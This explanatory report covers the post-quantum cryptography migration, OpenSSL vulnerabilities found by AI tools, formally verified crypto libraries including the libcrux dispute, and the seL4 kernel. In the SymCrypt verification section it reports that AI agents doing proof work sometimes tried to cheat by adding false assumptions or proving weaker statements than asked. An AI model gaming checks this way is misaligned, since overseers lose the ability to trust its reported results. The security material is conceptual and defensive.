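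In the press, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

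Outsiders have published guesses about which algorithm is affected. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed any of them.

It is also uncertain whether all three companies paused the research. Reuters' sources say they did, while VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to and that it is unclear whether all did. Soghoian writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, which is a stronger claim than either report makes.

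The most important confirmed fact for anyone running a computer system is that the problem is mathematical. Maintainers can patch a coding mistake and keep the algorithm, but if the mathematics is weak, even a perfect program is vulnerable and users have to switch algorithms.

### How recorded traffic becomes readable

A browser and a bank agree on a secret key by exchanging unencrypted messages, so anyone who records the connection gets those messages along with the encrypted data. The recording is useless today. If the eavesdropper later becomes able to solve the mathematical problem behind the key exchange, they can work out the key from the old messages and decrypt the data without breaking the secret-key cipher that protected it.

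The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once quantum computers can break the encryption. Security people call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Switching to post-quantum encryption cannot protect copies that an attacker already holds, so the date of the switch matters a great deal for data that must stay secret for a long time. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives medical records and government secrets as examples.

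Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 25 years, the hospital replaces its key exchange in 2030, and attackers can break the old one from 2040. Anything sent since 2015 will still be sensitive in 2040, so an attacker who recorded the traffic could read about 15 years of it, from 2015 to 2030. If the hospital finished in 2027 instead, the attacker would get about 12 years. The earlier move is worthwhile because it protects three more years of records, but most of the traffic at risk has already been sent.

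The date on which attackers succeed is the hardest of these dates to estimate. Forecasts used to depend mainly on progress in building quantum computers, which outsiders can follow at least roughly. But a mathematical discovery can come without warning, and AI models now make such discoveries more often. Even someone whose best guess is still 2040 should now assign a higher probability to a much earlier date.

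### Key exchange before signatures

Most migration plans replace key exchange first and signatures later, because an attacker usually gains nothing by recording signatures now and learning to forge them later. When a bank's server signs a message to prove its identity, the customer's browser checks the signature within a second. An attacker who learns to forge that signature in 2040 cannot impersonate the bank in 2026, because the browser has already finished checking.

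Signatures are also more awkward to replace. A browser trusts a website's certificate because a certificate authority has signed it, normally with a key certified under the authority's own top-level certificate. Every link in that chain has to change, in the right order. The new signatures are also much larger, at 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a single web connection may carry several.

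Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware, is an important exception to this order. A device typically checks the manufacturer's signature before it accepts new firmware, and the first check often relies on a hardware root of trust, a key or algorithm fixed permanently in the chip. If a water company installs a pump controller in 2027 and keeps it for 20 years, an attacker has until 2047 to find a way to forge that signature. The NSA therefore wants buyers to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures, and warns that they may otherwise have to replace the hardware.

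The usual order assumes that no attacker will be able to forge today's signatures before the replacements are in place. That assumption is somewhat less safe now that a future quantum computer is no longer the only danger, though the agencies' assessment that there is no immediate and widespread threat still supports it.

### Hybrids

Replacing an old scheme with a new one exchanges a known risk for one that is less well understood. A hybrid key exchange avoids this choice by using both schemes. Two computers run two key exchanges in the same connection, usually an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, and each produces its own secret. The computers then join the two secrets end to end and hash the result to get the session key.

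An attacker who recovers one of the secrets still lacks the other half of the input. A good hash function gives nothing away for a half-correct input, so the attacker has to break both exchanges. If each had a 5% chance of failing over some period, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

It is optimistic to assume that the two parts of a hybrid key exchange would fail independently, because the same AI model can work on both mathematical problems, and a mistake in the code that combines their secrets can undo the benefit of using both. Even so, a hybrid adds very little overhead. In the pairing that browsers commonly use, the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to an ML-KEM public key of 1,184 bytes.

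If one half of a hybrid fails completely, the hybrid is as strong as the other half. CIRG recommends combining schemes "based on different mathematical foundations". The common pairing of an elliptic-curve scheme with ML-KEM meets this recommendation, but a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half and leave only ML-KEM. Having two working halves in that situation requires two post-quantum schemes of different kinds. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of the lattices used in ML-KEM, as a second option for key exchange.

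Signatures can also be hybrid. The signer attaches two signatures, and the recipient accepts the message only if both are valid. Accepting a message with only one valid signature makes security worse, because a forger then needs to break only the weaker scheme. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report on the migration, covers both kinds of hybrid. Ivezic (2026) adds in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the report confirms a way for products with hybrid key exchange to pass the government's tests for cryptographic products.

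### Making algorithms replaceable

A hybrid gives more time to respond when one scheme fails, but the failed scheme still has to be replaced. The ability to do this quickly is called cryptographic agility, and Otto reports that the NSA, in its advice, treats it as being as important as the strength of any one algorithm. HAWK was withdrawn the day after an attack on it appeared, which caused no disruption only because nobody depended on it.

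An organisation first has to find out where it uses cryptography, which is tedious. A hospital might find it in web servers, backup tapes, staff badges, scanners and the remote-access software that suppliers use to service the scanners, and some of those suppliers may no longer exist.

Software must also allow for a change of algorithm. A program written around one algorithm, with that algorithm's key sizes built into its file formats, may need rewriting before it can use another. The change is easier if the program calls a shared library for an approved method and labels each stored file with the method used. Devices need spare capacity, because a controller with exactly 64 bytes reserved for a signature cannot accept one of 2,420 bytes. The NSA asks buyers to check that equipment has enough processing power and memory for future algorithms.

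Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can safely drop the old one. During the overlap, an attacker may be able to make two computers use the weaker option. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit the many web servers that still accepted deliberately weakened keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s. Agility therefore has to include turning old algorithms off. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) lists this among the NSA's instructions, including for the weaker options in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

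Replacement also requires an alternative to switch to. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key systems of diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". For example, the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme that uses unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for the smallest version of ML-KEM. The larger key is probably no more than a nuisance for a busy web server, but it could rule the scheme out for a battery-powered sensor.

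The group recommends that organisations adopting the current standards use the highest security level each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 roughly doubles the public key, to 1,568 bytes. Most computers can easily handle the increase, and the higher level leaves a larger safety margin if attacks improve.

### Hash-based signatures

Hash-based signatures are a conservative fallback that needs only a hash function nobody can run backwards, with no lattices, elliptic curves or other algebraic structure.

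The simplest version signs a single bit, a 0 or a 1. The signer picks two long random numbers, keeps them secret and publishes the hash of each. The signer then reveals the first number to sign a 0, or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the published hash. To forge the opposite bit, an attacker would have to find an input that produces the other hash.

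A real message is longer, so the signer hashes it to a 256-bit fingerprint and repeats the procedure for each bit. That takes 512 secret numbers, and the signature reveals 256 of them. Each number is 32 bytes, so the signature is 8,192 bytes. The signer can use these numbers only once, because a second signature would reveal more of them and let an attacker combine numbers from both signatures to forge another.

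Later designs overcome the limit by grouping many one-time keys under a single short public key. Some require the signer to keep count of the keys used, which is risky because restoring a server from an old backup can reset the count. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, does not need a count. However, its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of the smallest ML-DSA signatures, and signing is slow.

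Firmware can tolerate both drawbacks, because a manufacturer signs an update once and a few extra kilobytes hardly matter in a file of several megabytes. The security assumption is also about as modest as possible, since other signature schemes hash the message before signing it and so usually depend on a sound hash function as well as on their own mathematics. Hash functions are messy by design, like secret-key ciphers, so Green's argument that messiness frustrates even a very clever attacker should apply to them too.

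However, nobody knows a practical way to build secure public-key encryption or key exchange from hash functions alone. These therefore lack this fallback, even though they are the most urgent part of the migration because traffic recorded now could be decrypted later.

### Deadlines

The US timetable comes mainly from a June 2026 executive order and the NIST report by Moody and colleagues, published in October.

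| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2029 | Google's target for its own migration |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant key exchange |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods, the main public-key families in use today |
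| 2031 | The most sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant signatures |
| 2035 | Federal agencies must finish the whole migration |

Users may keep using a deprecated method but accept some risk. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will stop allowing the older methods after 2035. Otto writes that the executive order brought the whole federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin give 2035 for the full migration and earlier dates only for high-value and high-impact systems. Pogorelec, summarising the NIST report, agrees with Matishak and Martin.

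These dates may not last. According to Soghoian, NIST also announced on 3 December that it would soon release a faster schedule for retiring the older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, moved their own target from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their decision is probably the best public clue to how seriously they take the findings. It is weak evidence of how quickly other organisations can move, since an AI company controls most of its own software and has plenty of engineers.

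### The risks of haste and delay

Pogorelec, citing NIST, reports that previous cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. Much of that time goes on work that money and urgency can shorten only so far. For example, an organisation cannot issue new certificates before it has set up the authorities that sign them, or install an update before its supplier has written it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports the migration, worries about the NSA's use of the word "immediate". It considers starting immediately sensible but warns that finishing immediately would lead to outages. Government buyers also have few products to choose from. As of September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed the certification that federal purchases require.

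Soghoian compares a rushed migration to fixing the Y2K bug, which left software unable to handle the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing that organisations had then. He cites a recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. A failed update can immediately stop the systems of a hospital whose traffic an eavesdropper may never manage to decrypt.

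Another risk is flaws in the new code. Mythos Preview found flaws in cryptographic libraries that had been in wide use for years, and code written in a hurry for new algorithms will have had less review. In a hybrid key exchange, the older exchange still protects the session if a mistake makes the ML-KEM secret guessable, but it doesn't help if the mistake lets an attacker take over the machine.

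The harm from delay is easier to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. Attackers can record more encrypted traffic every day to decrypt later, and every long-lived device bought with older signature schemes may need replacing. CIRG also argues against waiting until the lattice results are settled. The older systems can be broken with far fewer quantum resources than the new lattice attack needs, so an organisation that waits keeps the weaker protection.

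The two concerns mostly apply to different tasks. There is little reason to delay turning on hybrid key exchange in a modern browser or web server, since it often takes little more than a configuration change and protects traffic recorded from then on against later decryption. Buying rules can also change immediately. Replacing certificates and old equipment should proceed more slowly, with tests and a way to undo each step. Richard Horne, who leads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar distinction in remarks that Otto quotes. He wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommends a "measured approach" for most others.

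### Secrecy and disclosure

Security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details after a patch exists. This practice works poorly for a mathematical weakness in encryption, because replacing the affected encryption everywhere may take a decade. Publishing the method early would give attackers years to use it.

Even the algorithm's name could help them by pointing them in the right direction, and Ducas considered finding that direction the harder part of the attack on HAWK. US intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, who calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results.

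Soghoian thinks the present silence is itself harmful, because organisations cannot tell which systems to fix first and so act on rumours or try to change everything at once. By his account, the experts who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems. He says only people with access to classified information can know whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses.

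His practical complaint is partly convincing. A hospital with one spare engineer would benefit from knowing which old algorithm to remove first. But the main advice would hardly change, because the hospital would still need to move to the post-quantum standards whichever older algorithm is affected, as R Street Institute also observes. Because of the silence, organisations mostly lack a sense of how urgent the work is, and a trusted panel could tell them without naming an algorithm or describing a method. CIRG did something close to this for the lattice papers, although those were about to become public. In a separate case, Google went further by proving that it had an attack without revealing it.

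Much depends on how long such weaknesses can stay secret. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. In the summer, a human researcher reached results on HAWK similar to Anthropic's within the same week. This suggests that secrecy gives defenders months, perhaps a year or two. That time is very valuable to a browser maker that can update a billion users in a few weeks, but of little use to the owner of a pump controller with a 20-year life.

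The case for pausing the research is weaker than the case for withholding its results. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their findings and are adding safeguards against customers who look for new attacks, but they defend the research. They write that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

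One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and the general gap between models also holds for code-breaking, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the American lead. These assumptions are highly uncertain. A short pause to secure the models and the findings could still be reasonable, especially if theft was the main danger.

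A long one would stop the companies from testing the schemes that everyone is being told to adopt. The proposed clearance rules would also make it harder for the companies to share their failed attacks, which CIRG has asked them to do. According to Geo News, a source warned that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

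## OpenSSL and formally verified cryptographic code

Replacing a weak algorithm helps only if programmers implement the new one correctly. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites an old case in which a mistaken change to OpenSSL in Debian, a Linux-based operating system, made cryptographic keys guessable.

### OpenSSL's January 2026 release

OpenSSL is a free cryptographic library that many web servers use to agree on keys, prove their identity and encrypt pages. It also reads certificates, key files and encrypted email, which come in old, complicated formats. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI-driven searches for flaws, estimates that more than 95% of IT organisations have OpenSSL somewhere in their systems.

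On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) rates one High, one Moderate and ten Low, and credits AISLE's researchers with reporting all 12. Someone outside AISLE had also reported the Moderate one.

| Kind of error | Flaws | Worst likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the memory set aside for some data | 4 | An attacker may be able to run code |
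| Using an invalid or empty memory address | 5 | The program crashes |
| Setting aside far too much memory | 1 | The service slows down or stops |
| Leaving the end of a file or message unprotected | 2 | An attacker can read or change that part |

Most of the memory errors occurred because the code used a length or data type from a file without first checking that it was valid. Only one of the 12 flaws was in a cipher, and the rest were in the surrounding code that reads files, follows network protocols or runs command-line tools.

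The High-rated flaw was in code that reads encrypted messages in a format used for secure email. OpenSSL copied one value from the message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. A malicious message could crash the program that read it, and might let the sender run code on the machine. The sender did not need a key, because OpenSSL copied the value before checking whether the message was genuine. Two weeks later, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that a second type of message had the same problem, according to a correction on Openwall's security mailing list (2026).

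*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's own account, which dates three of the flaws to between 1998 and 2000. They had survived two decades of audits and millions of hours of automated testing. Mraz's advisory is consistent with this dating, since exactly three of the flaws affect version 1.0.2, the oldest version it covers. The oldest flaws were not the most dangerous, since all three are rated Low and the High-rated flaw affects only version 3.0 and later.

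The advisory also supports AISLE's claim to have contributed five of the fixes. However, it credits people and does not mention AI, so the claim that an AI system made the original discoveries depends on AISLE's own account.

Other researchers soon found many more flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, the project's list for one widely supported version, has 65 entries for 2026 up to 17 November and four for 2025. The comparison slightly exaggerates the increase, because version 3.5 came out only in spring 2025. OpenSSL rated three of the 65 High, nine Moderate and 53 Low. Fifteen date from one day in June, and eight of those credit either an Anthropic employee or a researcher working with Anthropic and its model Claude.

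### Errors that memory protection misses

Memory-safe languages and newer hardware that catches memory errors as they happen would have stopped or limited many of these flaws. They do not help when a program uses memory correctly but computes the wrong result.

The Python library *cryptography*, which many Python programs use for encryption and signatures, accepted certain public keys that it should have rejected. A program that used one of these keys in a key exchange could give away a few bits of its private key, and signatures that relied on such a key were easy to forge. The flaw affects only one family of elliptic curves, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26007* describes it as difficult to exploit. The project's advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-r6ph-v2qm-q3c2* (2026), credits the discovery to Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and to Atuin, an automated discovery engine.

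OpenSSL had similar errors in 2026. A typing mistake had disabled a check on replacement root certificates, the certificates at the top of the chain of trust. Another error made one way of calling a cipher ignore the fresh starting value that the program supplied for each message, so messages encrypted under the same key lost their confidentiality.

An error disclosed in March undermined the move to post-quantum encryption. A server with a particular setting could choose an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange even when both sides supported a hybrid with ML-KEM. The connection still worked and looked encrypted, so users had no obvious reason to suspect that it lacked post-quantum protection.

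### How verified libraries are built

Formal verification can rule out memory errors and incorrect outputs. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University developed HACL*, the best-known verified cryptographic library. They wrote a specification and efficient code for each algorithm, and a machine-checked proof shows that the code is memory-safe and gives the specified output for every permitted input.

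Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a small example from ML-KEM, which does much of its arithmetic with remainders after division by 3,329. The specification just asks for the remainder. Division is slow, so the code instead multiplies the input by 1,290,168, which is 2^32 ÷ 3,329 rounded up. It then drops the last 32 binary digits of the result and uses what is left as the quotient. For an input of 5,000, this gives

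5,000 × 1,290,168 = 6,450,840,000

6,450,840,000 ÷ 2^32 ≈ 1.5, so the quotient is 1

5,000 − 1 × 3,329 = 1,671,

which is the correct remainder. The proof covers every input below 6,658 and also shows that no intermediate number is too large for the computer to store. A programmer could simply test all 6,658 inputs to this function, but not every input to a whole encryption routine.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They verified 16,680 lines of code, some of it experimental, against 2,827 lines of core specification. The proofs add another 125,000 lines, but a proof checker verifies them, so people can concentrate on reviewing the specification and the exact statement of each main theorem. AI agents did most of the proof work, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code. The agents sometimes tried to cheat by adding false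 assumptions or proving something weaker than asked.

To make the specification easier to review, the team copied the structure of the official standard, line by line where possible. They also tested the specification on official examples and proved general facts about it, including that decryption reverses encryption.

The work found real errors. One was in SymCrypt's code for SHAKE, a hash function that can produce output of any length. The code returned some wrong bytes when a program asked for the output in several pieces. The proof could not be completed for that case, and the AI agent working on it drafted a bug report and a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had independently found the same bug by comparing the results of different implementations, so ordinary testing can find such errors too.

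Verified code already runs in widely used products, as Ho and colleagues describe:

| Library with verified code | Some of its users |
|---|---|
| HACL* | Firefox, Python, the WireGuard private-network software |
| Fiat-Crypto | Google's BoringSSL library |
| AWS-LC | Many Amazon services |
| libcrux | Firefox, Signal, the OpenSSH remote-login software |
| Formosa | Signal, the security company PQShield |

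These libraries do not cover everything that OpenSSL does. For example, *GCD* (2026) notes that HACL* and libcrux lack some of the arithmetic needed to generate RSA keys.

Verified code can also be hard to adopt. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people use it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting. Firefox adopted HACL*, but with difficulty, because the generated code did not match the style of the code around it. Ho and colleagues try to avoid this problem by verifying code that SymCrypt's programmers have already written.

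### Timing leaks

A program can give the right answer and still reveal a secret through the time it takes. Suppose a door lock checks a six-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first digit is right. Someone with an accurate enough clock could find the digits one by one, in at most 60 guesses instead of a million.

Cryptographic code can leak keys in a similar way. OpenSSL disclosed three such leaks in September 2026, all in less common kinds of elliptic-curve cryptography and all rated Low severity. In the worst cases, an attacker who measured how long a server took to produce many signatures might eventually recover its private key.

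Programmers prevent this by writing constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret is. A constant-time lock would compare all six digits before answering. The code must also avoid using a secret to choose where in memory to look, because some locations respond faster than others.

Code written this way is often hard to read, so mistakes are easy to miss. Ho and colleagues found one in an existing implementation of FrodoKEM, the scheme based on unstructured lattices. A short constant-time function was supposed to return one value if two lists matched and another if they differed. It shifted a number by eight bits instead of 16, so it returned neither value for some lists that differed. As a result, the program could return information that depended on a secret when it should have rejected a message. Once the shift was fixed, the software automatically proved the function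 correct.

This was a wrong answer, so an ordinary correctness proof could detect it. A function that gives the right answer but leaks secret information through its running time would pass the same proof. Ho and colleagues do not prove that their code is free of timing leaks, and SymCrypt instead relies on separate tests of the finished program.

The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can also introduce side channels. Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a compiler may try to speed up constant-time code by adding a shortcut that depends on the secret, which makes the compiled program unsafe even though the source code was safe. Bhargavan worked on HACL* and co-founded Cryspen, which maintains libcrux. He acknowledges that libcrux has this problem and that Cryspen does not prove the compiled program free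 of side channels.

Jasmin, the language used for Formosa, avoids much of this risk. Its programs are close to the processor's own instructions, its compiler has been proved correct, and its tools can also verify that programs resist timing attacks. However, programmers need a separate version for each type of processor.

### Bugs in verified libraries

HACL* has the longest public record. Its 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which run alongside about 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan writes that most of the bugs users reported over nine years of use were in the unverified lines. A typical bug affected machines the project had not tested, which store the bytes of a number in the reverse of the usual order.

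Most of the bugs therefore came from little more than 1% of the code. This is good evidence that the proofs work, though Bhargavan gives no exact count and helped build the project he describes.

The developers also twice found errors in HACL*'s specifications. Such an error can be worse than an ordinary bug, because a proof may then confirm that the code does the wrong thing. Other projects have had the same problem, and astrangeattractor cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

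A specification can also be correct but cover too little. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives a simple example of a library that opens a file, reads up to 64 bytes at a time and closes it. The proof succeeds for every file up to 64 megabytes, but it covers only a program that reads once, so it doesn't reveal a bug in later reads. The library limits each read to the size of the whole file, when it should limit it to the bytes that remain. If a program reads a 100-byte file twice, the second read starts at byte 64, where only 36 bytes are left, and takes 28 bytes from whatever comes next in memory.

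### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026 a dispute began over how much of libcrux was verified. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software had found flaws in libcrux and related libraries. The firm's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) contrasts these flaws with Cryspen's advertising, which described libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance".

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) now lists 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The most serious in practice was probably a byte-order error that made Signal's post-quantum encryption fail to decrypt some messages. The table gives the causes of this and other flaws in HACL* and Cryspen's libraries.

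| Problem | Reported by | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong byte order on untested machines (HACL*) | Bhargavan | Unverified surrounding code |
| Decryption failures in Signal | Kobeissi | Unverified surrounding code |
| Missing check on keys for a common key exchange | Kobeissi | Unverified surrounding code |
| Reuse of a number that should be used only once | Kobeissi | Unverified surrounding code |
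| Wrong constant for ML-KEM | Kobeissi | Specification |
| Wrong multiplication rule for ML-DSA | Kobeissi | Specification |
| False claim about how ML-KEM stores data | Kobeissi | Proof |
| Possible timing leaks in constant-time code | Bhargavan | Compiler |

Bhargavan replied on 12 February that formal verification does not make a whole library bug-free. He accepted responsibility for one error, in fallback code that had never run on the machines he tested, and attributed another to an unverified wrapper around HACL*. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also pointed out that libcrux was still in pre-release and that its documentation listed which parts had proofs. Cryspen had begun to make that documentation more precise.

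This answers the complaint about the nine flaws in unverified code fairly well, since they arose where HACL*'s history suggests bugs will appear. It is less convincing for someone who relied on the advertising and never checked which parts had proofs.

The reply came before Kobeissi's argument about specifications, and it does not address the other four flaws. In Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", Kobeissi describes a mistake in the ML-KEM specification that went unnoticed because the developers had assumed that the code matched the specification instead of proving it. An attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mismatch. Reviewers should therefore look first for assumed steps, because the proof checker accepts them without proof.

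The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account on GitHub, which hosts the code, and of closing its proposed fixes. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting some of the problems it fixed. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that firmly takes Kobeissi's side.

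By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised the total to 16 flaws in six Cryspen projects. Kobeissi also argues in *Verification Facade* (2026) that hax, the tool that translates libcrux's code into a form suitable for proofs, can change the code's meaning in ways that matter for security. The proof would then describe a slightly different program from the one people run. Ho and colleagues use other translation tools, but also list them among the things users have to trust.

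Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library. The projects differed mainly in how clearly they explained what their proofs covered and how regularly they rechecked those proofs.

### How many flaws a proof would prevent

Verified algorithms could have prevented roughly nine of the 65 flaws OpenSSL listed for 2026, or about one in seven. About a dozen of the flaws are in the code for ciphers, signatures and key exchange, which is the part that libraries like HACL* mostly verify. Three of these are timing leaks, which a proof of correct output would not rule out. To prevent the other nine, the specification would have to cover unusual cases such as an empty message, where several of the errors appeared.

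The project's own assessments also suggest that few of the flaws are in the core algorithms. Only two of the 65 flaws affect OpenSSL's FIPS module, the part that contains algorithms approved for US government use. The figure is low partly because the module leaves out some less common ciphers that had flaws.

Verification would prevent far more if it also covered the code that reads files and messages. Nine of January's 12 flaws involved invalid memory addresses or writing outside the permitted memory, and a proof of memory safety would rule these out. An attacker might still be able to stop a memory-safe service, because a safe program may shut itself down when it receives bad data. Ho and colleagues therefore also prove that their code never stops in this way.

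All three OpenSSL flaws rated High in 2026 were memory errors in code that handles messages. Replacing OpenSSL's ciphers with verified ones would not have fixed any of them.

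## seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof

An attacker who exploits a memory error in OpenSSL gains control of the program that was using the library. The operating system, and above all its kernel, determines how much further the attacker gets.

### Kernels and microkernels

A processor runs code in either a privileged or an unprivileged mode. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in the privileged mode, where code can read and change all of the machine's memory and control every device. Unprivileged code can use only the memory that the kernel has assigned to it, and must go through the kernel for anything else, such as opening a file.

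The kernel enforces all the boundaries between programs, so a flaw in it exposes every program running on it. An attacker who takes over a phone's weather app gets that app's data, but one who takes over the kernel also gets the banking app's data and any encryption keys in memory.

Most kernels are very large. Linux has about 40 million lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that mainstream systems contain thousands of bugs. At one bug per 1,000 lines, Linux would have about 40,000. Most would not affect security, and no computer uses all of the code, much of which supports hardware it does not have. Public vulnerability lists still show about ten critical exploits for Linux a year.

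A microkernel contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. The file system, network software and device drivers run as separate, ordinary programs, so an attacker who exploits the printer driver controls only the printer driver. This shrinks the trusted computing base, so the isolation between programs depends on the hardware and tens of thousands of lines of kernel code rather than tens of millions.

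Tens of thousands of lines of code can still contain serious mistakes. Heiser, whose group at UNSW Sydney created seL4, cites critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial microkernel systems that lack a proof of their code. QNX runs in more than 275 million cars, according to a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Heiser refers to whole products, so some of the flaws may lie in the services around the kernel rather than in the kernel itself.

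Qubes OS applies the same idea to desktop computers, also without a proof. It runs a person's work, banking and casual browsing in separate virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. A malicious attachment opened in the browsing machine cannot read the bank statements in another. The network card also has its own virtual machine. This separation relies on Xen, the program that runs the virtual machines. Xen is far smaller than Linux, but its developers still regularly fix security flaws. In 2015 they fixed one that had for years let some virtual machines, including those in Qubes, take over the whole computer.

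Qubes runs ordinary Linux and Windows programs, which makes it much more practical than seL4 for an office worker or a journalist. It protects well against flaws in those programs, but its users are exposed if an attacker, with or without AI, finds the next serious flaw in Xen before Xen's developers do.

### Capabilities and isolated components

seL4 has between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of code. Its designers left out everything that can work in unprivileged mode, so it has no file system, no network software and almost no device drivers. Its main job is to control which program may use what.

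seL4 uses capabilities to control what each program can access. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and records what its holder may do with that object. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory. A program can use the capabilities it holds but cannot forge new ones or add rights to existing ones. A program without a capability for a block of memory cannot read that block, whatever code it runs.

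Most operating systems instead attach a list of permitted users to each object, which can lead to the confused deputy problem. Suppose a printing service has permission to write to every file in a system folder, and a malicious program asks it to save a print log over the password file. The operating system allows the change because the printing service has permission, even though the malicious program does not. Under seL4, the malicious program would have to send a capability for the password file with its request, and it doesn't have one.

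A program can give another program a capability with the same rights or fewer, and can revoke it later. seL4 treats memory similarly. At start-up it gives all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the rest. To have the kernel create an object, a program must then supply the memory from its own share. Many kernels instead take this memory from a shared pool, which one program can exhaust, bringing down the others.

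A newer version of seL4 also limits how much processor time each program can use. The designer of a car might allow the network driver two microseconds in every ten, or 20% of the processor's time, so that faulty or malicious driver software cannot delay the code that controls the car.

Heiser describes a shop payment terminal built this way on LionsOS, an operating system that UNSW is developing on top of seL4. Each driver and service is a separate component, and the designer fixes in advance which components may communicate. The graphics driver comes from Linux and runs in its own virtual machine. An attacker who took over that driver could not reach the network connection. They could still show a customer the wrong price, because isolation limits which other components an attacker can reach but does not repair the one they control.

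### The chain of proofs

Other microkernels use isolation too, and a few use capabilities, but seL4 differs in having a series of machine-checked proofs that connect its security properties to the code on the machine.

Its specification states what each kernel operation should do. The first proof shows that a kernel with this specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity, for example, means that no program can change data unless its capabilities permit the change. The second proof shows that the C code, which programmers wrote, does only what the specification allows. The third shows that the binary, the sequence of processor instructions that the compiler produces, does the same as the C code. A bug in the compiler therefore cannot break the guarantee. For integrity, the argument has this form, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

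what the binary can do ⊆ what the C code can do ⊆ what the specification allows ⊆ what the permissions allow.

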